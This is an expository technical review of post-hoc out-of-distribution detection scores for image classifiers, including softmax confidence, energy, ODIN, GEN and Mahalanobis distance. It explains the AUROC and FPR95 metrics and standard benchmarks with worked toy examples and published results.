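# Post-hoc scores for out-of-distribution detection, from energy to activation shaping, and how stable their rankings are

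## What a post-hoc detector is and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are networks trained on labelled photographs to sort new ones into a fixed list of classes. Images of the same kind and classes as those in the training set are in-distribution (ID) data. An OOD input is an image from outside that distribution, usually one whose true class is not on the list. A post-hoc detector takes an already trained classifier and uses its outputs or internal values to compute a score, a single number that indicates how closely an image resembles the training data.

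A classifier trained on ten classes has no output for "none of these", so it has to label a photograph of a fox as a cat, a dog or another of its classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the premise behind this design the closed-set assumption, which is that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption fails in practice, and the classifier's confidence is a poor warning when it does. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it random noise. The network gave its top digit an average probability of 91%.

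Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that real digits tended to get higher probabilities than noise, so comparing probabilities separated the two fairly well, even though 91% would be misleading on its own. They therefore proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's probability for its top class, as a baseline score for others to beat. Researchers still report it beside every newer score.

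Researchers in several neighbouring fields work on nearly the same problem under other names. In open-set recognition, they train a model on some of a dataset's classes and test it on all of them. Salehi and colleagues describe novelty detection as the extreme case, with a single known class. Anomaly detection differs a little more, because its training data may contain some anomalies.

### From the image to the score

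Follow one image through the network. A long stack of layers turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features (or activations) of the penultimate layer. ResNet-50, the standard network in this research, has 2,048 of them. Write the list as h. The last layer is linear: for each class k it multiplies the features by a row of weights, adds them up with a constant, and so produces one raw output, the logit

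zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ.

The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

As a toy example, suppose a photograph of a fox produces the features (3, 1). Let the weights be (1.5, −0.5) for cat, (0.5, −0.5) for dog and (−0.5, 1.5) for truck, with all constants zero. The logits are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the classifier gives the fox a 93.6% probability of being a cat. If the cat logit were 2, the probability would be 66.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the misplaced confidence to the fast-growing exponential, which turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty. The probabilities must also add up to one over the known classes, whatever the picture shows.

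Detectors differ mainly in where along this path they take their reading. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, sort 21 of them into four families:

- Logit-based scores read the end of the path. MSP is one, and energy, which combines all the logits into a single number, is another.
- Feature-based scores read h and measure how far it lies from the features of the training images. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance belong here.
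- Activation- and weight-based scores step in between the features and the logits. ReAct clips the features, ASH prunes and rescales them, SCALE rescales them, and DICE prunes the weights of the last layer. The detector then recomputes the logits and usually takes their energy.
- Hybrid scores such as ViM use features and logits together.

The boundaries are partly a matter of taste. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) class ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE as hybrids and add two groups, one for detectors that use earlier layers and one for detectors that use gradients.

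However the score S(x) is computed, the system compares it with a threshold λ, accepting the image x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and rejecting it as OOD otherwise. The system might send a rejected image to a human or withhold its answer. Sign conventions vary between papers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used test suite, defines the score so that a higher value means OOD. The choice of sign makes no substantive difference, but it matters when comparing formulas across papers.

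### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers grade detectors with two measures that treat ID and OOD images separately, because plain accuracy is a bad way to grade them. If one image in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts every image is right 99% of the time.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It is 50% for chance and 100% for perfect separation, and it does not depend on a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

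Here are invented scores from two detectors for ten images, five ID and five OOD. The scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10 because only their order matters.

| Image | Status | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | ID | 10 | 9 |
| Cat in grass | ID | 9 | 7 |
| Dog running | ID | 8 | 6 |
| Dog asleep | ID | 7 | 5 |
| Truck in fog | ID | 2 | 4 |
| Fox | OOD | 6 | 10 |
| Wolf | OOD | 5 | 8 |
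| Teapot | OOD | 4 | 3 |
| Brick wall | OOD | 3 | 2 |
| Random noise | OOD | 1 | 1 |

AUROC is the share of pairs of one ID and one OOD image in which the ID image scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 25 pairs. With detector A, the four clear cat and dog pictures score higher than all five OOD images, which gives 20 pairs, and the foggy truck scores higher than only the noise, which gives one more. The AUROC is 21 out of 25, or 84%. With detector B, all five ID images score higher than the teapot, the wall and the noise, which gives 15 pairs. Only the first cat scores higher than the wolf, and no ID image scores higher than the fox, so the AUROC is 16 out of 25, or 64%.

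FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of the ID images, which means all five here. Detector A must lower its threshold to 2 to accept the truck, so it also accepts the fox, wolf, teapot and wall, and its FPR95 is 80%. Detector B can accept all five ID images with a threshold of 4. The only OOD images it accepts are the fox and the wolf, so its FPR95 is 40%. Detector B is therefore clearly better on FPR95, even though A is clearly better on AUROC.

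A single badly scored truck made A's FPR95 much worse because the sample is tiny. In a real test the threshold sits at the 5th percentile of thousands of ID scores, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. AUROC instead averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would choose in practice.

Published results show the same disagreement. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the large classifier EVA02-L on 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show none of its 1,000 classes. Energy beat MSP on FPR95, 67.2% to 70.5%, but lost on AUROC, 68.9% to 74.4%. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) found the reverse with another network and 10,000 pictures of plants. Energy won on AUROC, 88.48% to 87.59%, but lost on FPR95, 64.91% to 63.69%. These conflicts are smaller than the one in the toy example. The FPR95 gap on EVA02-L is about 22 images, and Rozumnyi and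 colleagues calculate a margin of up to 3.9 points for any single FPR95 value at that sample size. Still, when a paper reports only one measure, the score it ranks first can be one that ranks lower on the other measure.

The name FPR95 is also ambiguous. It is short for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but it doesn't specify whether ID or OOD is positive. Rozumnyi and colleagues treat ID as positive, as does the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, which, taken literally, makes FPR95 the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the toy table, this version gives 20% for A and 100% for B, so their order reverses again. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, provided the sign of the score changes too.

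AUROC and FPR95 don't measure how often an alarm will be right, since that also depends on how common OOD images are in use. Suppose that one image in a thousand is OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 20%, which would be very good on many of the tests below. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the detector rejects about 50 ID images in every 1,000 images and has an 80% chance of catching the one OOD image. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does vary with the proportion of OOD images, but most later comparisons emphasize AUROC or FPR95.

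### What post-hoc rules out

A post-hoc detector does not change the classifier's weights. This rules out retraining with a special loss or an extra output, as well as outlier exposure, which trains the network on OOD images so that its predictions on them have low confidence. The detector may still use ID training images, for instance to estimate what typical features look like. Many detectors also have one or two settings, and choosing them without outliers is a separate problem.

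Post-hoc detectors are practical because they need no retraining. Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, and the people who deploy one often did not train it. Krumpl and colleagues add that nobody knows before deployment which OOD inputs will turn up, so a method that needs examples of them has to rely on a guess. Post-hoc detection also need not change the classifier's accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every post-hoc detector on ImageNet has the same ID accuracy, 76.18%, because the classifier is the same. Even when a detector clips or prunes features, the class can still be chosen from the original ones.

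Most of the training methods Zhang and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by less than one point, but a few lowered it much more. One based on contrastive learning reduced a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 77.25% to 61.60%. Retraining sometimes improves detection. On the same CIFAR-100 task, outlier exposure reached 88.30% AUROC on the harder group of OOD images, compared with 80.27% for MSP on an ordinary classifier. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain largely to the training outliers, which resembled one of the test sets. On the easier group, which the training outliers did not resemble, outlier exposure reached 81.41%, while a plain nearest-neighbour score on the ordinary classifier reached 82.40%. On full ImageNet, post-hoc detectors had the best results.

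Post-hoc scores can still be slow to compute. On about 60,000 images, Huang and Li needed 3.1 minutes for MSP and 145.4 minutes for a Mahalanobis score.

### The standard test sets

A test needs a classifier, ID images that the classifier has not seen, and OOD images, which are easiest to take from another dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, using scenes from the SUN dataset and noise as OOD images. With SUN as the OOD set, MSP already reached 95% AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 91% on CIFAR-100. Later papers kept the CIFAR classifiers but took OOD images from other small-image datasets, including street-view house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes.

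Huang and Li moved the test to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger pictures. They built four OOD sets and tried to exclude ImageNet's classes from all of them, though others later found some ID images in sets of this kind. Three of the sets have 10,000 images each. The first covers 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The second covers 50 nature scenes from SUN, such as forests and icebergs, and the third covers 50 categories from Places, another scene collection. The fourth set is all of Textures, which has 5,640 pictures of surface patterns. These four sets became the usual test for ImageNet detectors.

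Nearly all of this is far-OOD, meaning that the images clearly differ from the training classes. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) criticizes the classic small-image tests because their ID classes are things like cats, cars and birds, while their OOD images show bedrooms and towers. Near-OOD images are semantically close to the training classes, such as a dog breed that is not among those classes, and are more likely to cause problems when a classifier is used in practice.

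OpenOOD brought this into a fixed scheme. When Zhang and colleagues looked through more than 100 papers, they found little agreement on which OOD sets to use, and some authors had trained or tuned their detectors on the very OOD images they then tested on. Version 1.5 of the suite settles the sets and groups them:

| Classifier trained on | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
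| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, or a 200-class subset) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images, and OpenImage-O comes from Open Images. OpenOOD's ImageNet test leaves out SUN and Places, so its far-OOD average is not directly comparable to an average over Huang and Li's four sets.

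The suite also supplies code, a public leaderboard and validation images whose classes do not appear in the test set. For CIFAR and the 200-class subset, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 three times and average the results; for full ImageNet, they use pretrained networks. They report mean AUROC per group, weighting each dataset equally, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which has eight times as many images. Papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still use these groups.

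"Near" and "far" mean slightly different things in different rows of the table. Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR sets by content, but they grouped the ImageNet sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, because ImageNet's classes are too varied to sort by content. MSP on a ResNet-50 scores 76.02% AUROC on ImageNet near-OOD and 85.23% on far-OOD, but this way of grouping nearly guarantees a gap in that direction. On CIFAR-100, where they grouped by content, MSP does slightly worse on the far group (77.76%) than on the near one (80.27%); a classifier can give a confident answer for an image that is nothing like its training classes.

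Krumpl and colleagues add an "extreme" group to the near and far ones, which tests an ImageNet classifier on handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing. They also add a group of synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failure. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses a similar near, far and extreme split and extends it to medical images.

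All of these tests define "outside" by class, so a detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog if dogs are a known class. Zhang and colleagues test this separately, in what they call full-spectrum detection, by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the ID images. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%, which suggests that their scores respond to unfamiliar style as well as unfamiliar class.

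## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs: softmax confidence and energy

The simplest post-hoc detectors use only the logits. Most of them need no training images and no computation beyond a forward pass. They differ in how they turn the K logits, one per class, into a single score.

### MSP and the maximum logit

In terms of the logits, the baseline score is

MSP(x) = exp(z_max) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

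where z_max is the largest logit. Pearce and colleagues looked in 2021 for the reason MSP works as well as it does, even though softmax confidence is so often misplaced. According to Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, they traced it to the near-optimal shape of the decision boundaries and to the way deep networks filter their inputs.

MSP is particularly weak when many classes look alike. Suppose a picture of a husky gets logits of 12 for husky, 12 for malamute and 0 for truck, while a picture of a teapot gets 4, 1 and 0. The husky's MSP is 50% and the teapot's is 93.6%, so MSP ranks the teapot as more familiar. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using z_max as the score, without normalising it. The husky then scores 12 and the teapot 4.

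On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, using the maximum logit instead of MSP raised mean AUROC over five OOD sets from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene classes absent from its training data, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 got slightly worse. With an ImageNet classifier, AUROC on Textures rose from 80% to 87%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap much less, the average gain was 0.14 points.

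The husky's low MSP is still useful because it correctly indicates that the classifier may have picked the wrong breed. Ray and Srivastava cite work by Xia and Bouganis, who found that many detectors that beat MSP on OOD images are worse at telling correct from incorrect answers on ID images.

Researchers still disagree about how much the logits other than the largest matter. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises the maximum logit score for ignoring them and argues that a softmax with a temperature generally separates ID from OOD images better, contrary to the 2019 finding. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues combine the maximum logit with a few of the next-highest ones, choosing how many for each model. They report an FPR95 on ImageNet 6.73% lower than with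 the maximum logit alone.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax and added a temperature and a small change to the image. Their detector, ODIN, works in three steps:

1. Divide every logit by a temperature T, apply the softmax and take the largest probability, S(x; T).
2. Compute how log S changes with each pixel, and move every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
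3. Run the changed image x̃ through the network and use S(x̃; T) as the score.

The temperature matters because of how the exponential treats the runner-up classes. At T = 1, MSP depends almost entirely on the closest rivals of the top class, since the exponential makes all the others negligible. At a large T such as 1,000, the softmax is nearly linear, and Liang and colleagues show that the ranking then follows the average gap between the top logit and the rest:

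U(x) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ (z_max − zₖ).

For the husky this is (0 + 12) / 2 = 6, and for the teapot (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5. A large temperature therefore corrects the order while still using the softmax. The pixel change raises log S by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. It helps because Liang and colleagues found that this gradient tends to be larger for ID images, so the same change raises their scores more.

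ODIN improved greatly on MSP when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures. FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% with a DenseNet and from 38.9% to 23.4% with a Wide ResNet. ODIN helped much less with near-OOD images. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

The tuning also favored ODIN in these results, because Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives each OOD dataset in the test its own ε, although nobody deploying a detector knows in advance which dataset it will face. Liang and colleagues write in an appendix that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant. ODIN is also slower than the other scores here, because it needs a backward pass and a second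 forward pass for every image.

### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score with nothing to tune. The energy of an image is

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ / T).

ID images should have low energy, so the score is the negative energy, −E(x). At T = 1, this is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. For the teapot, the three exponentials sum to 58.3, so the negative energy is log 58.3 = 4.07. Many later detectors, including ViM, build on this quantity.

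Negative energy at T = 1 is a smoothed maximum of the logits. It is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. As T approaches zero, it becomes the maximum logit. As T grows, it approaches the mean of all the logits, apart from a constant. The mean logit is a poor score. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on classifiers that assign several labels to each picture, it reached 47.9% AUROC on one dataset, compared with 90.9% for the maximum logit. Liu and colleagues also found that temperatures above 1 made energy worse, so they fixed T at 1.

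Taking the logarithm of MSP gives the relation between the two scores:

log MSP(x) = z_max − log Σₖ exp(zₖ) = z_max + E(x).

Another way to put this is that log MSP is the negative energy after subtracting z_max from every logit, with the sign reversed. The subtraction leaves the gaps between the logits intact and discards their common level. Two sets of logits with the same gaps show the effect:

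| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0005 |
| 5, −3, −4 | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.0005 |

MSP cannot distinguish these images, and raising the temperature does not help, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Liu and colleagues argue that this loss of information is systematic. ID images tend to have a higher z_max and a lower E, so adding the two to get log MSP cancels part of the difference that a detector needs.

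They illustrate this with one hand-picked pair, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN. The classifier's confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity above, the top logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum logit separates this pair just as well.

### How much energy improved on MSP

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues take a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and test it on six OOD sets. These include images from iSUN and LSUN, which are collections of scenes. The labels "crop" and "resize" refer to two ways of fitting the pictures into 32 by 32 pixels.

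| OOD set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| LSUN (crop) | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN (resize) | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| Mean | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

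The abstract gives the 18-point fall in FPR95. Mean AUROC rises by less than one point, and AUROC falls on Textures and SVHN. When both metrics fall, energy accepts fewer OOD images than MSP at the 95% threshold but more at some other thresholds.

Similar classes may explain why the gain shows up mostly in FPR95. Many of the ID images with the lowest MSP, which set the FPR95 threshold, are probably images for which two similar classes have close logits. Liang and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 dog whose logit for "dog" is close to its logit for "cat" and far above those for the vehicles. Such an image has a low MSP but can still have an energy typical of ID images. Raising the scores of a few such images changes the 5th percentile a lot but barely changes AUROC, which averages over all ID-OOD pairs. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

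The two measures agreed better on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60% and AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%. However, Huang and Li's result with pictures of plants shows that the advantage in FPR95 is not dependable on larger images.

### Whether energy measures density

Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". If that were right, ranking images by energy would mean ranking them by how likely they are under the training distribution, which would be a principled reason to prefer energy to MSP.

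The first half of their argument is a definition. Any energy function can be turned into a density by writing

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible images. Then log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Since Z is the same for every image, nobody needs to compute it, and −E ranks images exactly as p does. But this p is whatever density the energy implies. The same formula would turn the average brightness of a picture into a density. The argument still needs a reason to think that p resembles the distribution of the training images.

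Liu and colleagues look for that reason in the training loss. For an image of true class y, a classifier normally minimises

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

If −z_y is the energy of an image paired with its correct label, gradient descent lowers that energy and raises the energies of the wrong labels. When the true class dominates, E(x) is close to −z_y, so training should lower the energy of the training images overall.

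This step holds up reasonably well. The loss pushes z_y up in proportion to 1 − p_y and pushes every other logit down in proportion to its probability. If the logits could move independently, the resulting change in −E would be proportional to

p_y(1 − p_y) − Σₖ≠y pₖ²,

which is positive whenever the true class is already the most probable one. The push dies away as p_y approaches 1.

The training loss alone cannot make energy follow the density of the data, because the loss depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same amount g(x) to all of a trained classifier's logits, where g is any function of the image, leaves every probability unchanged, and therefore the accuracy and the training loss too. But the negative energy becomes −E(x) + g(x), so a suitable g can make it rank images in any order. For example, setting g(x) = E(x) turns the logits into log-probabilities and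 gives every image an energy of exactly zero, which reduces the energy detector to 50% AUROC. Adding g can also change the maximum logit's ranking arbitrarily, but it doesn't affect MSP or ODIN because g cancels out of both.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) had already noted this "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. Their joint energy-based model, JEM, uses it by adding a term for log p(x) to the usual loss. That term lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model itself. Ordinary classifier training has no such sampled images, so it does not directly raise the energy of images unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues see avoiding JEM's difficult and sometimes unstable optimisation as an advantage, but that optimisation is what would connect the energy to a density.

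With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, JEM's learned density had an AUROC of 67% against both SVHN and CIFAR-100, while the softmax confidence of the same network reached 89% and 87%, respectively. Liu and colleagues report 91% and 87% on these two pairs for the energy of an ordinary classifier. Energy therefore did better without density training than with it, although the networks differ, so the comparison is not controlled. Density can also fail badly as a score. Glow, a generative model that Grathwohl and colleagues tested on the same task, had an AUROC of 5% on SVHN, which means that it nearly always gave house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it had learned from.

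A defender of energy can reply that g is not arbitrary in real networks. The last layer is linear, so a common shift made there must come from adding the same vector to every class's weights. The gradients of the loss with respect to these weights sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average weight vector. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, then shrinks that average towards zero. In a network trained this way, the mean logit ends up nearly the same for every image, which constrains g.

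That is a good answer to the objection that energy is arbitrary. It doesn't support the density claim, because the level now depends on a convention about weights and not on how common an image is. It also changes what the toy example shows, because such a network could hardly produce both (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4), whose means are 4.3 and −0.7. If the mean is fixed, the maximum logit ranks images exactly as ODIN's average gap does.

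In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, ODIN came close to energy even though its score does not depend on the common level of the logits. Its FPR95 was 35.71% on CIFAR-10 and 74.64% on CIFAR-100, against 33.01% and 73.60% for energy. Most of the improvement over MSP could therefore be obtained from the gaps between logits alone, though ODIN's pixel changes may account for part of it. Energy probably works because it measures how strongly the features point to any known class, with less weight on whether a second class comes close.

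Liu and colleagues also trained on the energy directly, fine-tuning the network with a penalty on ID images whose energy was too high and on outliers whose energy was too low. This cut the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.01% to 3.32%. The fine-tuned method is no longer post-hoc, and most of the benefit seems to come from the outliers, since outlier exposure reached 8.53% with the same outliers.

### GEN

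Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, returned to the softmax probabilities and tried to get more out of them. Their generalised entropy score works with any trained softmax classifier and needs neither training images nor outliers. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, the documentation of a software version, gives the formula as

G(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ^γ (1 − pⱼ)^γ,

where the sum runs over the k largest probabilities and γ lies between 0 and 1. The recommended value is 0.1. A higher G means more OOD-like, so −G is the score in the convention used here.

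The small exponent magnifies differences close to certainty. With two classes, a top probability of 0.99 gives G = 1.26 and one of 0.9999 gives 0.80. This changes only the spacing between scores, because G always ranks images as MSP does when there are two classes. With more classes, the order can change too. Suppose two images in an eleven-class problem both have an MSP of 90%. For the first, nearly all the remaining 10% falls on one other class, with one in a million left for each of the other nine. For the second, it is spread evenly over the other ten classes. G is about 3.8 for the first image and 7.1 for the second. GEN therefore scores an image as much more in-distribution when the remaining probability falls on one similar breed than when it is spread over all the other classes.

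The same exponent makes the choice of k important. A probability of one in a million still contributes 0.25 to the sum, so on ImageNet hundreds of negligible classes could outweigh the few that matter. Dropping the smallest probabilities prevents this but adds a setting, k, that energy and MSP do not have. GEN uses only probabilities, so adding g(x) to the logits leaves it unchanged. Like MSP, it gives the two images in the earlier table the same score, but its ranking cannot change with a shift that the training loss does not determine.

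## Scores computed from the features: Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and ViM

The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. These directions make up the null space of the last layer. If an image's features change only within the null space, its probabilities, its energy and every other logit-based score stay the same.

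The fox photograph from the earlier toy example shows this. Suppose it has a third feature, which has zero weight in the cat, dog and truck logits. The logits are then 4, 1 and 0 whether the features are (3, 1, 0) or (3, 1, 5). If the third feature is close to zero in all the training images, a value of 5 is a clear sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't affect MSP or energy, because both are computed from the logits alone. The same problem occurs in real networks. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers altered images drastically while changing their features only within the null space. The altered images looked nothing like the training data, but the classifier's confidence stayed high.

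Computing the score from the features avoids this loss, but the detector must then estimate from training images what normal features look like. Logit-based scores can skip this step because a high logit already indicates a known class. Mahalanobis distance fits a Gaussian to each class, nearest-neighbour distance keeps the training features themselves, and ViM fits a flat subspace.

### Mahalanobis distance

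Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treated the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud around the class average. Every class has its own centre, but all of them share one covariance matrix, which describes the cloud's width in each direction. The detector works as follows:

1. Average the features h of the training images in each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
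2. Subtract from each of the n training images the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance of what remains: C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_c(i))(hᵢ − μ_c(i))ᵀ, where c(i) is the class of image i.
3. For a new image, compute d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for every class, and use −min_c d_c as the score.

Suppose the nearest class mean is (3, 1) and the two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image with features (5, 1) is 2 units from the mean along the first feature, which varies widely within the class, so d = 2²/4 = 1. An image with features (3, 2) is only 1 unit from the mean, but along the second feature, which hardly varies, so d = 1²/0.25 = 4. The second image is therefore more unusual for the class, even though its straight-line distance from the mean is smaller.

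The same calculation works in any number of dimensions after rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of C:

d_c = Σᵢ aᵢ² / λᵢ,

where aᵢ is the deviation from the class mean along direction i and λᵢ is the variance in that direction. Directions with the least variance get the largest weights. Since all classes share C, −d_c/2 is also the log density of the class Gaussian, up to a constant. Mahalanobis is therefore a density score in a sense that energy is not, although the density is that of a fitted model of the features and is only as good as the fit.

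Lee and colleagues combined features from several layers, but most later work uses only the penultimate layer. When Wang and colleagues tested BiT, a 101-layer ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, adding lower layers reduced mean AUROC from 86.62% with the penultimate layer alone to about 56%.

### Where the Gaussian model breaks down

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes is partly necessary. With 2,048 features, the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and no ImageNet class has more than 1,300 training images. A covariance matrix fitted to a single class would have zero variance in more than 700 directions, and so no inverse.

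Too little data can make even the pooled matrix inaccurate, because inverting it magnifies errors in the smallest variances. Suppose a network has 512 features, all with a true variance of 1, and only 1,024 training images are available. According to random-matrix theory, the smallest estimated variance is about (1 − √(512/1024))² = 0.086. The detector then gives that direction nearly 12 times the correct weight, and the few images that deviate along it look like outliers. With a million images and 2,048 features, the same formula gives 0.91, so a shortage of images is not the main problem on ImageNet.

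Mahalanobis can fail badly on ImageNet. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested it on an ordinary ResNet-50 with the four OOD sets of Huang and Li. Its mean AUROC was 55.47%, and its AUROC on SUN was 42.41%, which is worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10 the same score had roughly matched energy, with a mean FPR95 of 37.94% against 38.02%. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger number of classes and the more complex data, which make the Gaussian assumption less plausible. They also warn that the matrix inverse can be numerically unstable.

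The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues' 86.62% on BiT also comes from a classifier with 1,000 classes. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two networks that differ in the same way. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) trained with the augreg recipe classifies 84.5% correctly. Mahalanobis works much better on the ViT, even though the ViT is the less accurate classifier. With NINCO as the OOD set, its FPR95 is 31.3% on the ViT and 58.2% on SwinV2-B.

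Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, samples from a single Gaussian have nearly the same length. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean zero and variance 1, the typical length is 32 and its standard deviation is only 0.7. The training features of SwinV2-B vary in length far more than they would under the fitted Gaussians, both between classes and within them. The classes also differ in how widely they spread, so a single covariance matrix overstates the spread of some classes and understates that of others. Müller and Hein measure this mismatch with a number that would be zero if all classes had the same covariance. It is 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT.

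The Mahalanobis score on SwinV2-B depends largely on the length of the feature vector. Longer vectors get larger distances, whether the image is ID or OOD. When Müller and Hein shortened the feature vectors of OOD images, detection got worse.

A black or single-colour image has so little variation that it often produces small activations, and therefore a short feature vector that is classified as ID. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with such simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if FPR95 reached 10%. Mahalanobis failed 10 of the 17 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from pairs of images and captions.

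### Normalising the features first

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector h by its length, giving h/‖h‖. The class means and covariance are computed from the normalised training features, and the detector normalises each new image's features in the same way. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that this leaves nothing to tune.

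On SwinV2-B, normalising cut the mismatch between class covariances from 0.26 to 0.12 and the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Both networks that had failed many of the artificial-image tests passed all 17 with normalisation. The errors on ID images also became more evenly spread across classes. At the usual threshold, the detector rejects 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If these 2,500 rejections were random, they would come from about 920 of the 1,000 classes. They came from only 634 classes without normalisation and 728 with it, so some classes still have a disproportionate number of rejections.

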